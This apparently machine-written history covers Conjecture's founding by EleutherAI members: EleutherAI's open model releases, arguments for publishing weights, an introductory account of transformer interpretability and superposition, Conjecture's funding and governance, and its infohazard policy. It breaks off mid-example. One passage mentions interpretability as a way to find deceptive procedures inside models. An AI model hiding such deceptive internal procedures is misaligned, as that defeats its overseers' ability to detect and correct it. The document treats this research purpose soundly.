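# Conjecture's founding by EleutherAI members and its first research agenda

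## How EleutherAI worked, and the basic ideas of interpretability

Conjecture is a London company that researches AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour announced it in April 2022. Leahy and Black came from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that did its research in public and gave away the language models it built. Conjecture, by contrast, would keep its work internal unless it decided to publish it after a review.

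### From a chat server to a 20-billion-parameter model

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. By doing this repeatedly, it can write, translate or answer questions. In 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, then the largest language model, and offered access to it over the internet without releasing the model itself.

EleutherAI set out to build a free equivalent. According to EleutherAI's July 2021 retrospective, the plan began with a half-joking exchange on another group's chat server, after Leahy had seen a paper that made training on such a scale look almost feasible. Leahy still had access to a large allotment of TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, which a Google research programme had provided for an earlier project. In July 2020 Leahy, Black and Leo Gao, whom EleutherAI lists as its founders, opened their own server on Discord, a chat platform. *EleutherAI*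 (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), a paper by five participants on how the group worked, describes the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields.

EleutherAI's first major result was a body of training text, which it gathered because OpenAI had not released the text used to train GPT-3. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes the collection, 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources, including biomedical papers, court opinions, patents, computer code, film subtitles and the emails of the bankrupt company Enron. The paper appeared on New Year's Day 2021. The next day, EleutherAI announced an agreement with CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, the graphics chips that most developers use to train large models. CoreWeave would supply enough GPUs to train a model on the scale of GPT-3. No money changed hands, but in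 return EleutherAI would thank the company prominently, try to produce a smaller version that was cheaper to run, and publish the result for anyone to use.

EleutherAI released its models in order of size, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion, on the Google chips. The group had treated them as practice and left them on its hard drives for months before releasing them on 21 March 2021. They drew far more attention than anyone in the group had expected. GPT-J, with 6 billion, came out that June. A worldwide chip shortage delayed the CoreWeave machines until late 2021, and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, came out on 9 February 2022. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) report in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that they trained it for 1,830 hours on twelve servers with eight GPUs each.

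Stella Biderman, the project's lead scientist, later told the US Senate that three EleutherAI models had each been the largest open-source language model in the world on release. The exception is an 11-billion-parameter model called Megatron, which was public before GPT-Neo. Phang and colleagues leave it out of the comparison because it performed worse than much smaller models. This was still a striking record for unpaid people using borrowed hardware, though none of the three models came close to GPT-3 in size.

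### Working habits

Members chose their own projects. According to Phang and colleagues, a project usually began when a new publication or an open question caught someone's interest. That person ran the first experiments alone, and volunteers joined if the results looked promising. The project's members asked for a share of the pooled computing power, and perhaps a channel of their own, only once the project had a clear scope. In January 2021, for example, Phil Wang and Eric Alcaide began to reproduce AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Biologists and chemists joined the project's channel, and by June the group was large enough to move to a separate server.

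Members held their discussions in channels that anyone could read. The server had no membership roll, and only a few channels, for administration and moderation, were private. Members rarely used voice or video calls, so newcomers could search almost the whole history of a project. According to EleutherAI's second retrospective, the team training GPT-NeoX-20B left live charts of the run on a public web page without announcing them, curious to see who would notice. An anonymous user of the message board 4chan found the page, but the board's other users ignored it until somebody rediscovered it on 18 November 2021. Phang and colleagues knew of no other major laboratory that worked mainly in public view. BigScience, a comparable open project, coordinated on an invitation-only Slack, and LAION, another, did much of its research on a second, private Discord server.

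The group usually released its data, code and models. With GPT-NeoX-20B, it published the finished model and the code for training and testing it, and offered the partly trained versions saved during training. But release depended on somebody finding the time. The GPT-Neo models went unreleased for months, and the group's interpretability research was still unpublished in October 2022.

EleutherAI also trained its own large models, while many academic groups only studied models trained by others. Training was laborious. The GPT-NeoX team spent two weeks getting the connections between CoreWeave's servers to work properly, and then the run crashed more than once because the team forgot to clear the disk where it saved versions of the model.

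People who turned up and helped could become authors. Eric Hallahan, an undergraduate, first read the channels without posting, then helped with the early code for GPT-NeoX, and became one of the three lead authors of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, listed ahead of fourteen others. The paper's appendix lists each author's contributions.

EleutherAI had a reading group on interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a trained model. Its members looked for new papers on the subject and invited the authors to present them. Another group worked through a modified version of an introductory course on alignment by the researcher Richard Ngo.

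Nearly all of this comes from participants writing about themselves, and Phang and colleagues call some of their own evidence anecdotal. They are candid about the drawbacks, however. Volunteers lost interest and delivered work late or not at all. Other laboratories could take an idea from the channels and publish it without credit, a risk the group accepted in order to work openly. The drawback most relevant to what came later was that EleutherAI could deliberate over a major release but could not vet every conversation, so it relied on community norms to keep harmful information from spreading.

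### The case for releasing model weights

A model's weights are essentially its parameters, and anyone with a copy can run, alter and examine the model without asking its maker. Publishing them was EleutherAI's most contested practice, because many people who worry about advanced AI think that anything that speeds up its development leaves less time to make it safe. The group shared the worry. Gao and colleagues wrote in the Pile paper that the dataset might well bring powerful AI closer, but argued that nobody could realistically halt the technology and that the alignment problem could be solved only by working on actual systems.

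Leahy and others made the fuller argument in a blog post and in the appendix to the GPT-NeoX-20B paper. Leahy published the post, *Why Release a Large Language Model*, on EleutherAI's site in June 2021, and it also summarises some of Leahy's earlier writing. Leahy wrote the appendix's passages on alignment with Leo Gao, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell.

According to the post, some safety research, above all interpretability, requires access to a model's weights, because a customer who sends text to a company's server and gets text back cannot look inside the model. Small models are a poor substitute, because certain abilities, such as picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, become noticeable only at larger sizes. The post also argues that because GPT-3 had existed for a year without catastrophe, another model of that size would not cause one either, and that researchers could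 use the time before models became truly dangerous.

EleutherAI also argued that releasing a model would do little to speed up AI. It held that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done on the day OpenAI published the paper, because the paper revealed that the method was simply to take a known design and spend more money. OpenAI had estimated its lead over imitators at about six months at best, and companies in several countries were already building their own versions. Black and colleagues add that the organisations pushing hardest on capabilities already had better models, so they had little to gain from a weaker free one. Academics and independent researchers had nothing comparable and stood to gain a great deal. The benefit would therefore go mostly to people with less money, who Black and colleagues expected would include a larger share of those working on ethics and alignment.

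The post also discussed propaganda and spam. Leahy had argued that language models were only the latest tool for attacking a society's shared sense of what is true, and that hiding one tool would not fix the underlying vulnerability. The post compares them to Photoshop, arguing that the sensible response there was to study image manipulation rather than ban it.

The 99% figure is a guess, and the reasoning about secrets is in tension with itself. If knowing that something can be done speeds up a field, then showing that volunteers can do it in their spare time provides the same kind of knowledge, and the post itself uses EleutherAI's example to show how easy it had become. As evidence of benefits, Black and colleagues could cite seven works on the limits and ethics of language models, some of them early interpretability research, that earlier public models had made possible. The team had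 also hoped that the partly trained versions of GPT-NeoX-20B would help researchers study training, but by the second retrospective nobody had made a serious request for them.

The argument applied only to models well behind the best ones, and this condition matters more for Conjecture's history. The blog post states that the group would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what it might do. The appendix likewise bases the decision on the circumstances of this release and says that every developer should consider what to release, how and when. Someone who held this view in February 2022 could consistently favour secrecy about other results two months later.

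### Neurons, weights and activations

The GPT-NeoX-20B appendix lists mechanistic interpretability first among the kinds of research that access to weights makes possible. The hope is to find deceptive or otherwise harmful procedures inside a model before they cause harm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Behavioural testing, by contrast, feeds a model inputs and records its outputs without examining the computation between them.

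The computations themselves are simple arithmetic. A neural network consists of many small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. The best-known such function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one as it is:

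output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

Suppose the weights are 2 and −1 and the constant b is −1. For the inputs 3 and 1, the sum is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, and the neuron outputs 4. For the inputs 1 and 3, the sum is 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, and the neuron outputs 0. The neuron outputs 0 below a threshold, and above it the output rises in proportion to the excess. Without the threshold, any stack of layers would be equivalent to one formula of multiplications and additions, no more capable than a single layer.

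Once training is over, the numbers 2, −1 and −1 are the same for every input. The outputs 4 and 0, which researchers call activations, exist only while the network processes one particular input. A training program sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them a little at a time so that the network's predictions improve. Developers therefore don't know what procedure the numbers in the model implement, even though they know every number.

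### Inside a transformer

GPT-3 and all of EleutherAI's language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most interpretability researchers use the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study from the AI company Anthropic.

The network first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (6,144 of them in GPT-NeoX-20B). This vector then passes through all the layers (44 in that model). Each layer reads from the vector by multiplying it by a matrix (a table of weights), and writes to it by adding a new vector to it. The running total is called the residual stream. At the end, the network converts the total at the last token into a score for every possible next token.

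Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens using heads that work independently, 64 per layer in GPT-NeoX-20B. For a given token, a head scores that token and each earlier one, then converts the scores into shares that add up to one. It takes a short vector from each of those tokens, mixes the vectors according to the shares, and adds the result to the given token's stream. In the sentence "Anna left early because she was tired", a head could carry information about Anna to the position of "she". One set of weights determines where the information comes from and another determines what the head copies, so researchers can study the two separately.

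The other part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which contains the neurons. For each token separately, it reads the residual stream, passes the numbers through a row of neurons with a ReLU or a smoother function of similar shape, and writes the result back. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer network, the neurons in the layers so far outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, and their outputs can reach later layers only through the stream.

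"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", published in December 2021, reported results for very small transformers with one or two layers and no MLPs. It explained how particular attention heads let these models continue a pattern that had occurred earlier in the same text. It made much less progress on MLPs, which it called a major weakness. Conjecture began a few months later, and the MLPs' neurons were an obvious thing for a new group to study.

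### Features, directions and superposition

It is natural to hope that each neuron in a network represents one feature. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curved edge in a picture or the fact that a word belongs to a date. Features are hard to define strictly. When Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic returned to the problem in September 2022, in *Toy Models of Superposition*, they considered several definitions and provisionally defined features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron.

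Some neurons behave like this, especially in image models, but they seem to be rare in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, bits of programming code and proper names. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single feature is called monosemantic. For a neuron to count as polysemantic, Barez and colleagues also require that changing its activation alters the model's behaviour with respect to both of the unrelated concepts it responds to.

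One way around this is to look at combinations of neurons. For example, one neuron might output 1 for either of two features, "this token belongs to a date" and "this token names a city". That neuron is polysemantic, because an activation of 1 could indicate either feature. If a second neuron outputs 1 only for a city, subtracting its activation from the first neuron's gives 1 exactly when there is a date. Such a weighted combination is called a direction. On a graph whose axes are the two neurons' activations, each feature corresponds to an arrow, which need not lie along an axis. In the residual stream there is even less reason to expect a single number to mean something, because no threshold acts on each number separately, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically.

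Now take the second neuron away, so that both features must share the one that is left, and let that neuron pass on its sum without a ReLU, so that its value can be negative. The network can still manage. It writes +1 for a date and −1 for a city, and two neurons in the next layer read the value h:

date = max(0, h)  city = max(0, −h)

If only a date is present, h is 1 and the readings are 1 and 0. If only a city is present, h is −1 and the readings are 0 and 1. The scheme fails when a token has both features, as a city name in a date line might, because +1 and −1 cancel and both readings are 0. Whether this matters depends on how often the features coincide. If they are independent and each occurs in one token in a hundred, they coincide in one token in ten thousand, and the network loses 1% of the dates. If each occurs in half of all tokens, the network loses half of the dates.

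This is called superposition. The network stores more features than it has neurons, or more generally dimensions, which causes some interference between the features. The benefit outweighs the interference when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. Superposition works much better in high-dimensional spaces than the example suggests. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n.

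Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements on their own. In one experiment, they trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them with ReLUs. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two opposed pairs like the date and the city above. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. The researchers warned that it was very unclear how much of this carried over to real networks.

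Superposition and polysemanticity are easy to confuse. In the two-neuron example, the first neuron was polysemantic even though there was no superposition, because there were two dimensions for the two features. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), in which Conjecture's researchers took up the problem, treats superposition as one possible cause of some observed polysemantic neurons. It also questions the assumption, made throughout the account above, that a network represents each feature by a single direction.

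## Leaving EleutherAI and raising venture capital

EleutherAI paid no salaries and had no London office. Leahy began talking to investors about starting a company with both while the GPT-NeoX team was still working towards its 20-billion-parameter model. That company, Conjecture, produced the polytope paper.

### From a shelved idea to an announcement

According to a 2022 interview with Leahy, the idea of starting a company came up very early in EleutherAI's life, but Leahy set it aside to focus on open-source work. The idea came up again around September or October 2021, when Nat Friedman, then chief executive of the code-hosting company GitHub, offered EleutherAI help and gave it money. The two met for coffee in Germany, where Friedman asked whether Leahy had ever thought of starting a company and suggested a visit to the San Francisco Bay Area. The trip was also a chance to talk to Open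 Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and other potential donors.

Conjecture (2022) announced itself on 8 April 2022. The next day Adam Shimi, a previously independent researcher who had joined the company, opened a weekend Q&A on the forum LessWrong, titled *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (adamShimi, 2022). Leahy wrote there that Conjecture had been in the making for close to a year, so planning would have begun in the spring of 2021, some months before Friedman's approach.

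Other accounts give later dates. Outside critics, writing in 2023, described a team of four employees in late 2021. A company anniversary post from February 2024 dates the start to two years earlier, in a small coworking space in London. In a retrospective of 23 November 2022, Conjecture (2022) says it formed in March 2022 with three founders and five early employees, and EleutherAI gives the same month and numbers. Most of the disagreement disappears if some accounts date the planning, others the first hires and others the official launch.

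Leahy said that the founders had discussed their plans with many alignment researchers and funders, and that many of the first reactions were positive. Some people had worried about the for-profit form, the research directions and the founders' history with EleutherAI.

Leahy and Black left EleutherAI gradually. The group had released GPT-NeoX-20B a month before Conjecture formed, and the paper's preprint is dated 14 April, six days after Conjecture's announcement. That April, Leahy said they both still helped with moderation, organisation and the choice of projects at EleutherAI, but had less time for it than before. He didn't see this as a sharp break, because he had held a day job for most of EleutherAI's existence. A larger open model remained possible but was no longer a priority, and Black, who would have led the work, had much less time for it.

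They formally stepped down on 2 March 2023, in the preface to EleutherAI's second retrospective. Leahy wrote of handing full control of the group to trusted friends, and joined the board of the institute that succeeded it. For almost eleven months after Conjecture was announced, two of its founders were still officially leaders of an open collective while running a company that kept its work internal by default.

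### Dull work and other people's laboratories

Leahy most often said he left because nobody can make volunteers do dull work. Bugs went unfixed and data went uncollected because people wanted to spend their free time on something enjoyable. The pandemic had hidden the problem, since members had little else to do in the evenings. Once they had jobs and a social life again, few of them wanted to come home and spend two hours debugging.

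EleutherAI's record partly supports this complaint. Volunteers did finish GPT-NeoX-20B, and in announcing the model Black mentioned a year that included "aggressively boring debugging". Less glamorous work often stalled. The group took about a year to write a paper on VQGAN-CLIP, its widely used method for generating images from text. According to EleutherAI, three people developed the tuned lens in early 2022 as a tool for reading a model's provisional prediction after each layer. One of them then started a company, the others were busy, and the project languished until Nora Belrose picked it up.

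Leahy and Black wanted salaried colleagues because they disliked volunteer labour, but they could have found those at an existing laboratory. Ethan Perez, a language model safety researcher, raised this with Leahy in adamShimi's thread. He pointed out that large models take a great deal of time, computing power and engineering, and that other organisations with safety teams already had these resources. Splitting the field into many organisations would also make it harder for researchers to talk to one another, especially if one planned to keep its work private.

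Leahy answered that the founders' agenda differed enough from everyone else's that joining a laboratory would have meant compromising on it. Newcomers to a laboratory could not simply ask for a team to pursue their new ideas about GPT. Leahy expected the experience from EleutherAI to keep down the cost of building models, and thought that the company's own models would be useful in themselves. A laboratory that trains its own models can hold conditions constant between experiments, follow a model through training, and test whether an alignment technique still works as the models grow. Leahy contrasted this with Redwood Research, a Californian non-profit that Conjecture considered most similar to itself and that Leahy believed used only models that others had trained and published.

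The point about independence is hard to dispute, since a new employee rarely sets a laboratory's agenda. The point about models looks weaker in retrospect, because after eight months Conjecture reported good infrastructure for running large language models and interpretability experiments but did not list a large model of its own among its achievements.

Leahy also favoured a company because of how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people, might arrive. Conjecture took seriously the possibility that AGI was only about five years away, and Leahy considered even a 30% chance of this enough to act on. Conjecture aimed to be able, within five years, to use a billion dollars to reliably set up many teams of three to ten people, each pursuing a different approach to alignment. A volunteer group could not grow like that, and a team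 inside another laboratory would have had no say over its growth.

### Who joined

Conjecture described its founders and early staff as mostly EleutherAI alumni, together with formerly independent researchers such as Shimi. All three founders were EleutherAI alumni, though the term fits Gabriel Alfour more loosely. A biography of Alfour in ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of connor leahy* mentions a new programming language and a successful French cryptocurrency consultancy. Alfour became worried about AI after using GPT-3, studied the subject, joined EleutherAI and met Leahy there. He is not listed as an author of the Pile or GPT-NeoX-20B, but he was the only founder who had run a sizeable company, Marigold, which had more than thirty staff and did core development work on the cryptocurrency Tezos.

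The polytope paper, published that autumn, has eleven authors. At least four came from EleutherAI: the three founders and Kip Parker, who is listed as an author of the GPT-NeoX training software. The other seven are Lee Sharkey, Leo Grinsztajn, Eric Winsor, Dan Braun, Jacob Merizian, Carlos Ramón Guevara and Beren Millidge. None of them is listed as an author of the Pile, the GPT-NeoX software or the GPT-NeoX-20B paper. They may still have taken part in EleutherAI, which kept no list of members. But "mostly EleutherAI alumni" seems to describe the eight people of March 2022 better than the interpretability team of a few months later.

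The company grew quickly, to 18 full-time staff by the time of EleutherAI's second retrospective, and the critics counted at least 22 in 2023. Leahy said that Conjecture advertised its first hiring round with a single post on LessWrong, and that about one in three applications was really good. Conjecture offered pay competitive with the largest American technology companies. It also accepted posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, as job applications. This resembled EleutherAI's practice of judging newcomers by what they could do, except that people now had to be hired before they could contribute.

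Daily work moved from text channels to an office in Southwark, in central London. Conjecture strongly encouraged staff to work there so that they could argue over a proposal at any moment or work on code together. It did not require this, and some staff spent months abroad with their families while others could not move to London.

### Ten million dollars and one board seat

Conjecture named seven of its backers in the announcement. Besides Friedman, they were Daniel Gross, an investor who co-founded a start-up accelerator; Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded Stripe, a payments company; Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Tezos; Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Conjecture called the funding venture capital, which is money that investors put into a young company in exchange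 for shares. Friedman had previously donated to EleutherAI, and Alfour's company had worked on Tezos.

The announcement does not give the amount raised. Leahy told Perez that the founders had been looking for an investment of roughly eight digits, or at least $10 million. The 2023 critics estimated that Conjecture raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investment, and understood that venture investors owned around a third of the company. If the whole sum bought that third, the investors valued Conjecture at about $30 million when it had eight people and no product.

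Much of the money for alignment research came from effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Leahy said in adamShimi's thread that its funders were great at making small and medium-sized grants, but were generally not interested in giving eight-digit sums to an unproven team with unusual ideas. They also imposed more hurdles and conditions than the investors Leahy met in Silicon Valley, though some of the founders had expected investors to be more demanding. Leahy conceded that with more time before AGI, or with stricter terms from investors, they might well have chosen differently.

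Founders normally give up some control when they raise money from investors, because shareholders choose the directors and the directors can dismiss the chief executive. Conjecture's founders kept control of both the shareholder vote and the board. They held a supermajority of the voting shares and intended to keep it, preferably permanently, even if the company went public. Leahy held the only board seat and would have three votes if the board grew. He said the investors had been told all this plainly before they invested.

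This arrangement protected the research from shareholders, but there was no comparable safeguard against the founders. One participant in adamShimi's thread asked what would keep Conjecture faithful to humanity's interests if it built the first controllable AGI. Leahy replied that people have no reliable way to guarantee their good intentions to each other and that most attempts to do so are theatre. He offered his track record and a pledge to remain in control of the company. Leahy did not reply when another participant, Ofer, asked whether the other founders would make the same pledge if a majority depended on them, and whether Leahy could hand control to a chosen successor.

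The critics of 2023 proposed that voting power pass to an independent board once the company reached a certain value or AGI seemed near, while the founders and investors kept their financial stakes. They thought Conjecture's structure was worse than OpenAI's, where a non-profit then controlled the commercial company. Leahy's scepticism about guarantees is partly justified, since outside directors can also fail. But an independent board could have replaced a chief executive whose judgement had gone wrong, and Conjecture had no one who could do that.

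### A product plan without a product

Conjecture had told its investors that it would bring products to market, but in April 2022 it did not yet know what they would be. Leahy mentioned access to useful models over the internet, interpretability tools, and software as a service (online software, usually sold by subscription). The company planned to spend its first few months on infrastructure and models, then build several prototypes and develop whichever ones people liked. Leahy said that the investors cared more about progress than about early profits, and that it would have been unwise to settle on one main product when AI was changing so fast.

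The plan relied on separating two groups of employees. Researchers and engineers would build models for alignment work and make them available inside the company through an interface. A product team that needed to know little about machine learning would build applications on top of it. Leahy expected sales of these applications to bring in far more money than the company could otherwise have had, without taking people away from research.

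The founders also promised not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. Leahy argued that GPT-3-level models had already opened up far more uses than anyone had exploited, most of them rather boring, such as speeding up a business process. In his view, a company could make a large profit from these uses without having the best model, and it would face little competition because there was room for many others. Conjecture would ask outside researchers about a product's risks before releasing it.

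Ofer quoted the description of Conjecture as an AGI company on its website and asked how it would convince other AGI companies that it was not a competitor. Leahy called the wording overzealous and promised to change it. He admitted he had no concrete way to signal the company's intentions beyond public statements and consistent behaviour.

### Perez's objections, eight months later

Perez doubted that products would help at all. Donors sympathetic to effective altruism, including FTX, seemed to have plenty of money, Perez told Leahy, so a safety organisation did not need customers or outside investors. Perez also argued that products take a lot of resources to build and maintain, and that profitable ones are especially likely to intensify the race between AI companies.

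Leahy repeated that grants had been too small and had too many conditions attached, and added that FTX's grant programme, the Future Fund, did not exist when the founders were starting out. The fund did open only at the end of February 2022, after the talks with Friedman and shortly before Conjecture formed. Leahy also described the choice to raise venture capital as practical, saying the strategy would change if Open Philanthropy and FTX offered 200 million dollars a year for alignment work.

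Conjecture spent much of 2022 seeking money from grant funders, which does not fit well with Leahy's explanation of why they were the wrong source. In August it discussed its plans on Slack with the Future Fund's team and about fifteen people the fund had entrusted with money to give away. According to the critics, this round largely failed, and the grants Conjecture did receive were much smaller than it had requested. In November Conjecture admitted that approaching the established alignment funders had taken much more time than expected, including time that senior staff could have spent on research. It had also spent a few months shaping its research so that funders could follow it easily, which slowed the research down. It wrote that it should have built products earlier and focused more on venture investors.

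Perez was too optimistic about donors, at least in Conjecture's case. It is less clear that the donors were short of money. They may have judged that the company was not worth the funding it sought, and the critics, who thought its research weak, approved of their caution. Either way, Leahy's original assessment of grant funders was better than the decision to go back to them.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, a day after the Future Fund's staff resigned and twelve days before the retrospective came out. Conjecture refers only to "recent events" and says that alignment funding was heavily constrained even without them. The collapse removed the donor Perez had named as an example of abundant funding. Donations and investment had looked like alternatives in April, but Bankman-Fried was also one of Conjecture's backers, so part of both came from his fortune, and the collapse does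 not show that investors were the safer choice.

Perez's worry about effort proved premature, because for most of 2022 Conjecture had hardly started on products and they took little of its time. The search for grants, which products were supposed to make unnecessary, was taking senior people away from research. Only in the autumn did the company assemble a product team and set up Lemma Labs, a separately branded arm that would build many demonstrations quickly and see which of them gained users. It still maintained that this work drew nothing away from research. In early 2023 it released Verbalize, a tool that turns speech into text, and the critics estimated that about a third of its 22 staff were by then working on products. That is a considerable number, even if none of them would otherwise have been doing alignment research.

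The argument about races is the hardest to settle. Conjecture renewed its promise not to build models beyond the state of the art, and nothing suggests that it broke the promise in this period. The critics of 2023 were worried about what would happen later if one of its products succeeded. A competitor could copy the product and run it on a better model, and Conjecture would then have to train a frontier model itself or pay the companies it was worried about to use theirs. A visible success would also attract more investment into AI generally. Conjecture replied that the critics had misidentified the danger, since the leading laboratories were building superintelligence because they wanted to and not because investors demanded it. That may be so, but it doesn't address what would happen if a product succeeded. Verbalize's release did not test this, since it was a modest product in a market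 that already had several similar tools.

### EleutherAI after its founders

In April 2022 Leahy said that progress at EleutherAI did not seem to be slowing down. EleutherAI's second retrospective describes a lull from that month until July, when members sometimes wondered whether the group was finished. Former leaders had left for new employers, and the members who were still active worked mostly on projects run by other organisations. Each departure encouraged the next, because people wanted to be where the activity was. The group led very little research of its own in those months, apart from finally writing the VQGAN-CLIP paper.

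Conjecture was one of several places EleutherAI members went. Leo Gao, the third founder, joined OpenAI to work on alignment, and Ben Wang, who had also worked on GPT-NeoX-20B, went there to study language models. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, hired most of those with experience in generating images from text. Louis Castricato founded CarperAI to work on training models from human preferences, and Stella Biderman became heavily involved in BigScience. EleutherAI's *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther* notes that all the founders had left to do alignment research full time elsewhere, and the retrospective concedes that the group was then poorly placed to do such research beyond interpretability.

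Like Leahy, Biderman concluded that EleutherAI was too chaotic and was effectively teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, then asking them to work for nothing. Biderman had offers from companies that build language models but did not want to give up open-source AI. Biderman spent the summer of 2022 planning to turn the group into a non-profit research institute.

Leahy had concluded that hard problems needed a more structured organisation, and built one elsewhere. Biderman, however, thought people came to the server because they could watch researchers work and talk to them, so the remedy was to bring the work back into the channels. Biderman opened a public channel for Pythia, a set of language models for studying how models change during training, and persuaded Aran Komatsuzaki and Katherine Crowson to run their own projects on the server. With support from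 Stability AI, Biderman also helped past and present contributors find funding to treat EleutherAI as a part-time job.

Activity at EleutherAI recovered. The group released the Pythia models on 16 December 2022, and two papers cited them within a week. By early 2023 nearly a dozen people were working on interpretability papers, and the original channel was so crowded that the group had to split it. EleutherAI announced the institute on the day Leahy and Black stepped down. More than twenty regular contributors were now working full time, and Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit were in charge. EleutherAI promised to keep the server open and the research public, and Biderman compared it to a research institute with open doors, where anyone could walk in, listen to a meeting and join the conversation.

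EleutherAI could therefore pay people without secrecy or shareholders, but it still needed money from the industry. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists the institute's funders as five technology companies (Stability AI, Hugging Face, CoreWeave, Lambda and Canva) and Nat Friedman, who had now backed both organisations. Purohit told The NonProfit Times that forming a non-profit had allowed EleutherAI to take money from Hugging Face and Stability AI.

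The institute also remained poorer than its competitors. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still hiring away Biderman's staff at three or four times their pay, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*.

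## From open releases to non-disclosure by default

EleutherAI recovered by moving research back into channels that anyone could read. Conjecture had instead chosen from the start a publication model it called non-disclosure by default. Under this policy, announced in April 2022, work would stay inside the company unless an internal review cleared it. The company was worried about infohazards, or information whose spread could cause harm, mainly ideas that would make AI more powerful sooner. Readers immediately noticed the contrast with EleutherAI and asked whether the founders had changed their minds.

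### Leahy's explanation

Leahy replied that it was only a bit of a change. He wrote that EleutherAI had never had a rule of releasing everything and had tried to weigh the benefits and risks of each publication. In an interview that July, he said EleutherAI had discovered at least two ways of improving models before anyone else and had kept them secret. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to write out its reasoning before answering. EleutherAI published the idea later.

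As Leahy remembered it, volunteers on an open server had kept secrets astonishingly well when they chose to, but he thought there were obvious limits to containing information in such an open place. A remark in a public channel reaches strangers before anyone has considered whether it is dangerous, and nobody can take it back. Non-disclosure by default would give researchers time to think before sharing anything. Leahy told a questioner in adamShimi's thread that this policy would force the company to consider the long-term effects of each piece of research and spare it "retroactive damage control". He compared the rule to wearing a seat belt. He still expected to publish most of the interpretability work, perhaps nearly all of it.

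Conjecture would also keep its models private by default, releasing one only after considering the individual case and consulting alignment researchers outside the company. Leahy still defended EleutherAI's releases, arguing that the main danger was people knowing such models were possible.

Leahy thought safety research was almost guaranteed to produce dangerous ideas. A model that does what its users want is more useful, so progress on alignment can remove an obstacle to building powerful systems. Somebody studying a network's internals might also notice a cheaper way to train it. For that reason, he would not promise that Conjecture would share its interpretability tools, though he thought it probably would.

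Leahy also wanted employees to be able to ask for secrecy without harming their careers. He had heard that safety researchers at DeepMind met strong resistance from colleagues when they wanted to hold back the Chinchilla paper, which showed developers how to get better models from the same amount of computing power. This was hearsay, but the problem is plausible, because in a laboratory that normally publishes, a person who objects uses up goodwill by delaying other people's work.

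### The written policy

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, published on 29 July 2022, reproduces the company's internal rules almost in full. Several outside researchers commented on drafts, including EleutherAI's third founder, Leo Gao, and they did not agree on everything.

The rules cover only information that could speed up progress towards AGI, not information that would merely embarrass the company. Code, techniques and theories that make networks train faster count. The fact that Conjecture is using or interested in a published technique of this kind also counts, because its interest could draw attention to the technique. The policy gives five examples and otherwise leaves staff to judge what is dangerous.

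Conjecture also restricted what its own employees could know, and justified this with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. That falls to 21% if each person's chance is 95%, and to 4% if it is 90%. The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that lapses are independent, but the argument for telling fewer people does not depend on the exact numbers.

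Conjecture's policy classifies each project as secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project. Staff may share private information with named groups, such as everyone at Conjecture and Redwood Research, but not in a paper or forum post. They should use this level sparingly, because it is hard to say exactly who belongs to a group. Anyone may hear about a public project. The policy lists EleutherAI's open Discord channels among the public outlets, so Conjecture's staff could share only public information there.

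The rules apply to whole projects and code repositories where possible, because a few large secrets are easier to track than many small ones. Conjecture accepted that this would also keep some harmless material secret.

Every secret or private project had an access document, which recorded who knew about it and which details they could share more widely. Leahy, as "infohazard coordinator", had access to all of them, and Alfour, Black and Shimi were next in line. Conjecture reasoned that whoever ran the company needed to know about all of its work. Everyone else was to learn only what they needed to know, and ideally would not know how many secret projects there were.

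### How a finding would move through the procedure

Suppose a researcher on a public interpretability project changes a network to make its neurons easier to understand. The change works, but the network also seems to learn in two-thirds of the usual time.

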